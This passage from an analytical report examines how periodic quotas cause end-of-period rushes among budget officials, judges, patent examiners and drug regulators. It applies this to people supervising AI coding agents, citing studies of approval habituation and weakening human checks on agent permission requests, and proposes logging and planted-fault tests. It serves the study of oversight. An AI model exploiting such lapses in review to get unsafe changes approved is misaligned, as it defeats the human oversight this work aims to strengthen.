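The evidence for letting agencies keep unspent money is encouraging but limited. The one US federal agency that could carry over its computing funds had no year-end surge, but it may have differed from the others in other ways. A model by Liebman and Mahoney implies that allowing carryover more widely could bring welfare gains of up to 13%, and that partial versions would achieve much of the benefit, but the 13% is a prediction rather than a measured result.

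Officials also have to believe they can use the money later. *Tackling year-end spend-downs at the central government level* (Korac, Moser and colleagues, 2019), a study of changes to Austria's carry-over rules, linked year-end spending to uncertainty about the carry-overs and officials' fear of losing money they had saved.

The equivalent for a quota would be credit for extra cases. A reviewer who decided 12 cases against a quota of 10 would need only 8 in the next period. This would give people who reach the target early a reason to keep going, and would let a police officer save credit for a quiet month. It would do less for reviewers who put work off, because they seldom have credit to save.

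The evidence on carrying over funds applies only loosely to reviewers, because a reviewer with a backlog always has useful work to do. Letting reviewers carry a shortfall forward is a different change and could make the rush worse. Patent examiners could carry shortfalls forward until the end of the quarter, which is when their rushes were largest.

### Penalties for mistakes

Chen and Nagarathinam also propose penalties for rulings that higher courts reverse. Croatia already rewards judges for low reversal rates over several years, but the month-end surge persists, perhaps partly because hurrying has little effect on a judge's record. A municipal judge must decide the equivalent of about 165 standard cases a year, perhaps 65 of them in the last ten days of a month. If hurrying leads to one extra appeal per 250 month-end rulings, a judge would face one about every four years, and the higher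 court might still uphold the ruling.

The Patent Office's penalty is weak for a different reason. According to GAO, supervisors calculate a senior examiner's error rate by dividing the errors they find by all of the examiner's decisions, including those they didn't review. When supervisors did the minimum number of reviews, they checked about 6% of decisions. An examiner who made a mistake in every reviewed decision would therefore have an error rate of about 6%.

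Managers also have to enforce the penalties. In 2015, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General warned that the Patent Office's response might not discourage "mortgaging", in which examiners claim credit for unfinished decisions. Penalties are probably more useful when mistakes are common and easy to trace, as at the international bank that penalised officers for bad loans.

### Checking or holding back rushed decisions

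Another untested proposal from Chen and Nagarathinam is a second review of rulings made at the end of the period. If an office checked only last-day rulings, reviewers could avoid the check by finishing a day earlier, which might spread out the work or just move the rush to the day before. A check of rulings sampled at random from the whole period, with a higher chance of selection near the end, would be harder to avoid.

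The office would also need staff to do the checks at its busiest time. During the British push to clear old asylum claims, managers missed their target for checking decisions month after month.

The USPTO now checks senior examiners' first decisions regardless of when they make them, so examiners can't avoid a check by changing the timing of their work. The check is narrower than a full second examination. The USPTO describes it as a "streamlined review" of an application's independent claims and any dependent claims the examiner would allow.

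In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Cohen, Gurun and Li propose a "holding tank" for drugs, in which regulators would re-examine some of the drugs they approved in busy periods before letting companies sell them. They haven't tested the proposal, but they found that drugs approved in December had even more reports of adverse effects in years when the December surge was especially large. This gives regulators some reason to focus on the busiest periods.

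Holding drugs back would also delay good treatments. A second review can catch only problems visible in the evidence at the time, so it may miss rare side effects that appear after many more people take the drug.

Cohen, Gurun and Li also suggest requiring regulators to spread approvals more evenly over time. This wouldn't necessarily make reviews more careful, because a regulator could rush the work in December and announce some of the approvals in January.

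## What would periodic targets do to people supervising fleets of AI agents?

Periodic targets would probably lead people who supervise AI agents to approve many more items just before each period ends and check them less carefully. No one seems to have measured this directly. The closest evidence comes from a company whose staff rushed to meet a monthly quota for using AI, and from studies of how closely people check agents' work.

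An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as changing a program, instead of only answering questions. Most of the evidence is about code, where an agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone can review before merging it into the shared code. Agents may also ask for permission as they work, for example before running a command that deletes files.

### How many agents does one person supervise?

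Most people who use agents run only one at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week's use of Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, in June 2026. About 67% of people with business accounts and 64% of those with personal accounts never had two agents working at once, and most of the others never had more than two. Among OpenAI staff, 11% never ran more than one at once, and 29% had five or more working at once at some point in the week.

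The median OpenAI employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 agent-hours a day, or roughly three agents working around the clock, and their total had grown by 88% since April. OpenAI's staff aren't typical, because they know the tools well and can use them without limit, but employees elsewhere may come to resemble them.

A developer can run five agents without supervising them well. Olga Kundzich, chief technology officer of the software company Moderne, told LeadDev that developers can manage "a couple of parallel sessions at most", because they have to plan the agents' work, answer their questions and check the results at the end.

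### How closely do people check the work?

There seem to be no good figures on how many minutes people spend on each item. Researchers can see when an agent submitted a change and when a reviewer responded, but the item may have spent most of that time waiting. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites advice to review no more than 200 lines of code an hour, which allows 20 lines in six minutes. Developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time reviewing code, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week, according to research cited by Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*

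People who supervise AI agents have more and more to review. Houck reports that code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, while reviewers got to a shrinking share of them within 24 hours. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers. Of these, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

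Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Between the earlier and later halves, approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months. The researchers think reviewers got used to approving agents' work, but they didn't measure whether the work had improved, which would make more approvals reasonable. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same trend using the same collection of pull requests, so it isn't independent confirmation.

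Another trend seems to go the other way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human-written ones. Both trends could be real if people now examine more changes but look less closely at each. However, in 40% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues warn that whether independent review looks more or less common for agents' changes than for human-written ones depends on whether this developer counts as a reviewer.

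Many supervisors also rely on other AI systems for reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, among agent pull requests with a recorded review, AI alone reviewed 58% and people alone reviewed 8%. This is hard to reconcile with the 14% figure, although the two studies may have counted different pull requests.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

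An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives more reason for concern. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review worked badly.

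Supervision involves more than approving single steps, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work longer without approval but interrupt it more often.

### Which targets do employers set?

The best-documented targets are for AI use itself, and some employers have already abandoned them. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard of AI use, while Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping use to save money. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in October Amazon told engineers that using more AI doesn't necessarily mean doing better work.

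Software teams also work to release dates and to the ends of sprints, which are fixed work periods, often two weeks long. Companies such as Meta track how many changes each developer completes, but there seem to be no published figures on how many employers set quotas for it.

The closest measured example of a rush comes from a Chinese medical-device company that, from April 2025, required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an AI assistant. Gong, Hou and colleagues had the text and time of every query for their 2026 paper, *When Less Is More*. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries early in the month and 7–8% in the last few days, or about one and a half times an even pace. By comparison, patent examiners' last-day surge was nearly five times an even pace.

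Among employees who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries in a month and 95% sent no more than 220. According to a case note by Gong, Li and Pu, the company warned only people who fell below 180, so employees seem to have aimed for the announced 200 rather than 180. About 31% of queries were off-task or exact repeats of the employee's earlier queries, and the repeats clustered near the end of the month.

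Some branches later halved the target while others kept it at 200 for longer. Gong and colleagues compared them and found that the lower target cut queries by about 29 per employee a month, and 90% of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. The month-end surge also shrank. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. This result comes from only eight branches, but it held up in the researchers' checks.

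This is strong evidence that people will rush and pad their numbers to meet an AI-related quota. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because people who waste queries to meet a quota aren't approving anything.

### Does review get worse before a release or the end of a sprint?

There seems to be no direct study of whether people review agents' work less carefully near the end of a sprint, quarter or release cycle. The nearest evidence concerns the code people write before a deadline. *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) examined 371 releases of eight open-source projects. Commits (saved changes to the code) spiked in the week before 63% of GitLab's releases and 53% of Home Assistant's. Ansible had no such spikes.

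In about half of the projects, the estimated work needed to clean up the code grew faster as a release approached. The researchers classified these patterns by eye and didn't adjust for the amount of code. A busy week could therefore raise the estimate even if everyone took the usual care.

*Communication Practices in a Distributed Scrum Project* (2013) describes a student project with two-week sprints in which much of the activity also came at the very end. One team made 69% of the commits in that final rush, so teams on the same project can have very different habits.

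*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), which covers time pressure in general, counted nine papers in which it lowered quality and three in which it raised it. A heavy reviewing load may also lower quality. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that people who had taken part in more reviews of Chromium OS, Google's operating system, were less likely to spot security flaws. They may have been tired or short of time, or they may have lacked the special skills needed.

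Researchers could probably use existing data to look for surges in reviews before sprint ends and releases. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a dataset that the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton use, with 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. It includes code activity, project records and calendars. Until someone does this analysis, predictions about people who supervise agents are inferences from other kinds of review.

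### How does this work compare with the earlier settings?

Supervising agents resembles several earlier jobs, each in a different way. The work varies so much that the entries for agents in this table are partly judgements.

| | Agents' code changes | Agents' permission requests | Patent applications | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is work always waiting? | Often | No | Yes | Only if customers apply |
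| Who controls the timing? | The reviewer and whoever starts the agents | Mostly the agent's progress | The examiner | The officer and the borrower |
| Which decision is easier under pressure? | Usually approval | Approval | A first rejection | Approval, if the officer is short of a minimum |
| Can someone undo a mistake? | Usually, before release | Sometimes not | A rejection, in the next round; a grant, usually only through a later challenge | Seldom, once the bank has lent the money |
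| When do errors appear? | Within minutes or after years | At once or much later | Often only if someone objects | When payments stop |

A supervisor with a long queue of code changes can always decide on one more, as a patent examiner can with applications. A quota for decisions should therefore cause a late rush among supervisors who dislike reviewing and face few progress checks before the period ends. The quota should have less effect on the timing of permission requests, because an agent may be unable to continue until someone answers, so supervisors can't easily save these requests for the end of the period. Permission requests should surge only if people start more agents late in the period.

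Supervisors control when their agents start, so they can delay the work as well as the review. An agent may need only an hour for a task that would take a programmer a day, which makes it tempting to start late. Ten agents can then finish on the same afternoon, leaving the reviewer only that afternoon to check all their work. I expect more of the time pressure to fall on review than when people write the code themselves. If a colleague does the review, they will have to rush even though the supervisor caused the delay.

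Approving a change takes one click, but rejecting it may require an explanation and another review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. If the target counts merged changes, a rejection earns no credit, so approvals should rise near the deadline, especially among people just short of the target. They would be acting more like mortgage officers than patent examiners.

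A target that counts every decision could have the opposite effect. A reviewer could send a change back with a vague request to fix it, much as some examiners may have used quick rejections. This would gain the reviewer less time than a rejection gains an examiner, since an agent can return a new version within minutes instead of months.

Most of the harm from hasty approvals should come from actions that no one can undo. A team can usually reverse a merged change, but it can't take back a leaked password. Release dates add to the risk because a change merged on the last day gets the least testing. Some projects therefore set aside time before release to test and fix the code. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) cites a study that found a rush of commits just before this period began. A rush at that point should do less harm than an equal rush just before release.

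Some faults take a long time to appear, so the figures for a rushed quarter may look good when it ends. Figures from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, show how hard it can be to judge review quality. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) compared two six-month periods and found that recorded reviews per reviewer rose by 71% as fixes to older code surged. For every hundred fixes to catalogued security flaws, the number of follow-up repairs needed within 90 days fell from 4.4 in 2025 to 2.5. Reviewers may have coped well with the extra load, but the fixes may also have been easier, or people may have been too busy looking at old code to find the new mistakes yet.

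### What if agents can produce whatever the target counts?

Suppose a developer needs 20 merged changes in a sprint and has only 14 on the last afternoon. A patent examiner who was six short would have to examine six more applications, but the developer can ask an agent to split one change into six or to correct spelling in six files. This is much like sending repeated queries to reach a target of 200.

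If people do this, merged changes should cluster at exactly 20, and the last few should be unusually small. The error rate could even fall. Suppose reviewers miss two faults in 100 useful changes. If agents add 100 trivial changes with no faults, the rate drops from 2% to 1%, although the same two faults get through. The trivial changes would also take up reviewers' time and get them used to clicking "approve".

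### When would supervisors start early instead?

When results depend heavily on chance and missing a target has serious consequences, supervisors may do more of their work early in the period, as some police officers seem to. Suppose a supervisor needs one successful result from an agent by the end of the month, and each attempt takes a day and succeeds half the time. Starting on the last day gives a 50% chance of meeting the target. Starting with three days left and trying again after each failure raises the chance to 87.5%.

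A fleet makes it safer to wait until the last day. Three agents working separately that day have the same 87.5% chance of at least one success as up to three attempts made one at a time. But running them together takes three attempts instead of an average of 1.75, and leaves an average of 1.5 successful results to check that evening. The extra agents help only if they fail for different reasons. If the instructions are unclear, all three may fail together. Someone who started early could correct the instructions after the first failure. Starting early is most useful when attempts are expensive or likely to fail for the same reason.

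Front-loading is also likely among people who must find a set number of real problems in agents' records, because they can't create a serious problem to meet the target. They may start reporting trivial ones, though, as Washington State troopers turned to minor violations after missing a target.

### How many faults might a rush let through?

A worked example shows how much pacing could matter. The numbers are assumptions, not measurements. A supervisor has to review 600 items in ten working days and has six hours a day for it. Five agents that each finished two items an hour would produce this many in six-hour days. Of the 600 items, 5%, or 30, contain a fault. The chance of catching a fault in t minutes of review is

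1 − exp(−t/4).

The first few minutes therefore help most. Two minutes catch 39% of faults, six minutes catch 78% and ten minutes catch 92%.

At an even pace, the supervisor reviews 60 items a day for six minutes each and misses 30 × exp(−6/4), or about 6.7 faults.

If the supervisor behaves like the naive, present-biased reviewer who counts later effort at half weight, they never spend more than six minutes on an item, even on days with time to spare.

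| Day | Items reviewed | Minutes per item | Faulty items | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 281 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 64 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 85 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 170 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| Total | 600 | | 30.0 | 10.4 |

The supervisor misses about 10.4 faults, 5 of them on the last day, and leaves about 14 of the 60 available hours unused in the first seven days.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

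| Change | Missed at an even pace | Missed with a rush |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| The supervisor uses all six hours every day | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Six minutes of review catches only 13.6% of faults | 25.9 | 26.8 |

Using all the available time early in the period helps, but it doesn't make up for rushed reviews on the last day. A reviewer who spends eleven minutes instead of six on an early item catches some extra faults, but misses more by spending two minutes instead of six on a late one.

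The last row uses the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, although those testers were judging single commands rather than spending six minutes on each item. If people catch so few faults, working at an even pace would help them catch less than one additional fault in 600 items. Such a team would gain much more from improving how it checks items than from changing its schedule.

The example probably understates the harm in one respect, because it assumes that a reviewer gives the 170th item of the day as much attention per minute as the first.

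### What could a team log?

A team could detect most rushes by recording when each item was ready, when the reviewer opened it, when they made a decision and what they decided. The team should also record how far the reviewer was from the target at the time. If approvals jump only among reviewers who are just short of the target, the target is a more likely cause than a general habit of finishing work before the weekend.

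*Agile Metrics for a University Software Engineering Course* (2018) describes a measure called "At the Last Minute", which counts commits made just before the end of a sprint. A team could count last-minute approvals in the same way, as long as it compares the count with the number it would expect at an even pace.

To separate the effect of rushing from the effect of reviewers choosing different items at the end of a period, the team needs facts about each item that the reviewer can't change, such as its length, its test results and whether anyone could undo it. The team can then compare similar items that the same person reviewed on the last day and on other days. The time an item stays open is only a rough measure of care, because a reviewer may leave it on the screen during lunch.

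The log should also record each item's place in the reviewer's day. Attention may fade after dozens of approvals on any date, and the last day of a period has more approvals. Comparing the 60th item on the last day with the 60th on an ordinary day would help separate the effect of the date from the effect of a long session.

Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals for a second check. The run length that should trigger a check depends on how often people normally approve. At a 97% approval rate, 50 approvals in a row would happen by chance about 22% of the time. At a 42% rate, ten in a row would happen less than once in 5,000 tries. Both figures assume each decision is independent of the last.

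Planted faults would test care more directly. A team could insert harmless faults, count how many the reviewers catch each day, and remove any they miss before anyone uses the work. In the worked example, the catch rate falls from 78% at an even pace to 41% on the last day. A team would need about 27 planted faults on last days and 27 on other days to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large. With two-week periods and one planted fault per reviewer on each last day, one reviewer would need about a year to provide the data, but ten could provide it in three periods.

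For each real fault, the team should record when the item was approved as well as when the fault was found, and should follow every item for the same length of time after approval. Otherwise, recent approvals will look safer only because people have had less time to find their faults.

### Which targets fit this work?

For code changes, a team could reward prompt decisions alongside any quota, as the Patent Office did, and give equal credit for approving and rejecting. Rewarding speed suits work that spends most of its time in a queue, but it would work badly for permission requests, which people already approve too quickly.

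A limit on unfinished work may be more useful than a quota. In the worked example, the supervisor could start no new agents while more than 60 items (one day's work) were waiting for review. This would prevent 170 items from piling up on the last day, and padding the count with trivial changes would only fill the queue. No one seems to have tested whether such a limit improves review, and people might respond by approving items quickly to make room for more.

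If the aim is only to get people used to AI, a lower target may be enough, as it seems to have been at the medical-device company. Where the target is a release date, letting a late change wait for the next release may help, particularly if that release is only a few days away. Jenkins, one of the projects that Edbert and colleagues studied, releases every Tuesday and had no spike in commits around 62% of its releases, though one project is weak evidence.

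Actions that no one can undo shouldn't count towards a target. A supervisor who is one approval short on the last afternoon would then gain nothing by allowing an agent to delete a database.
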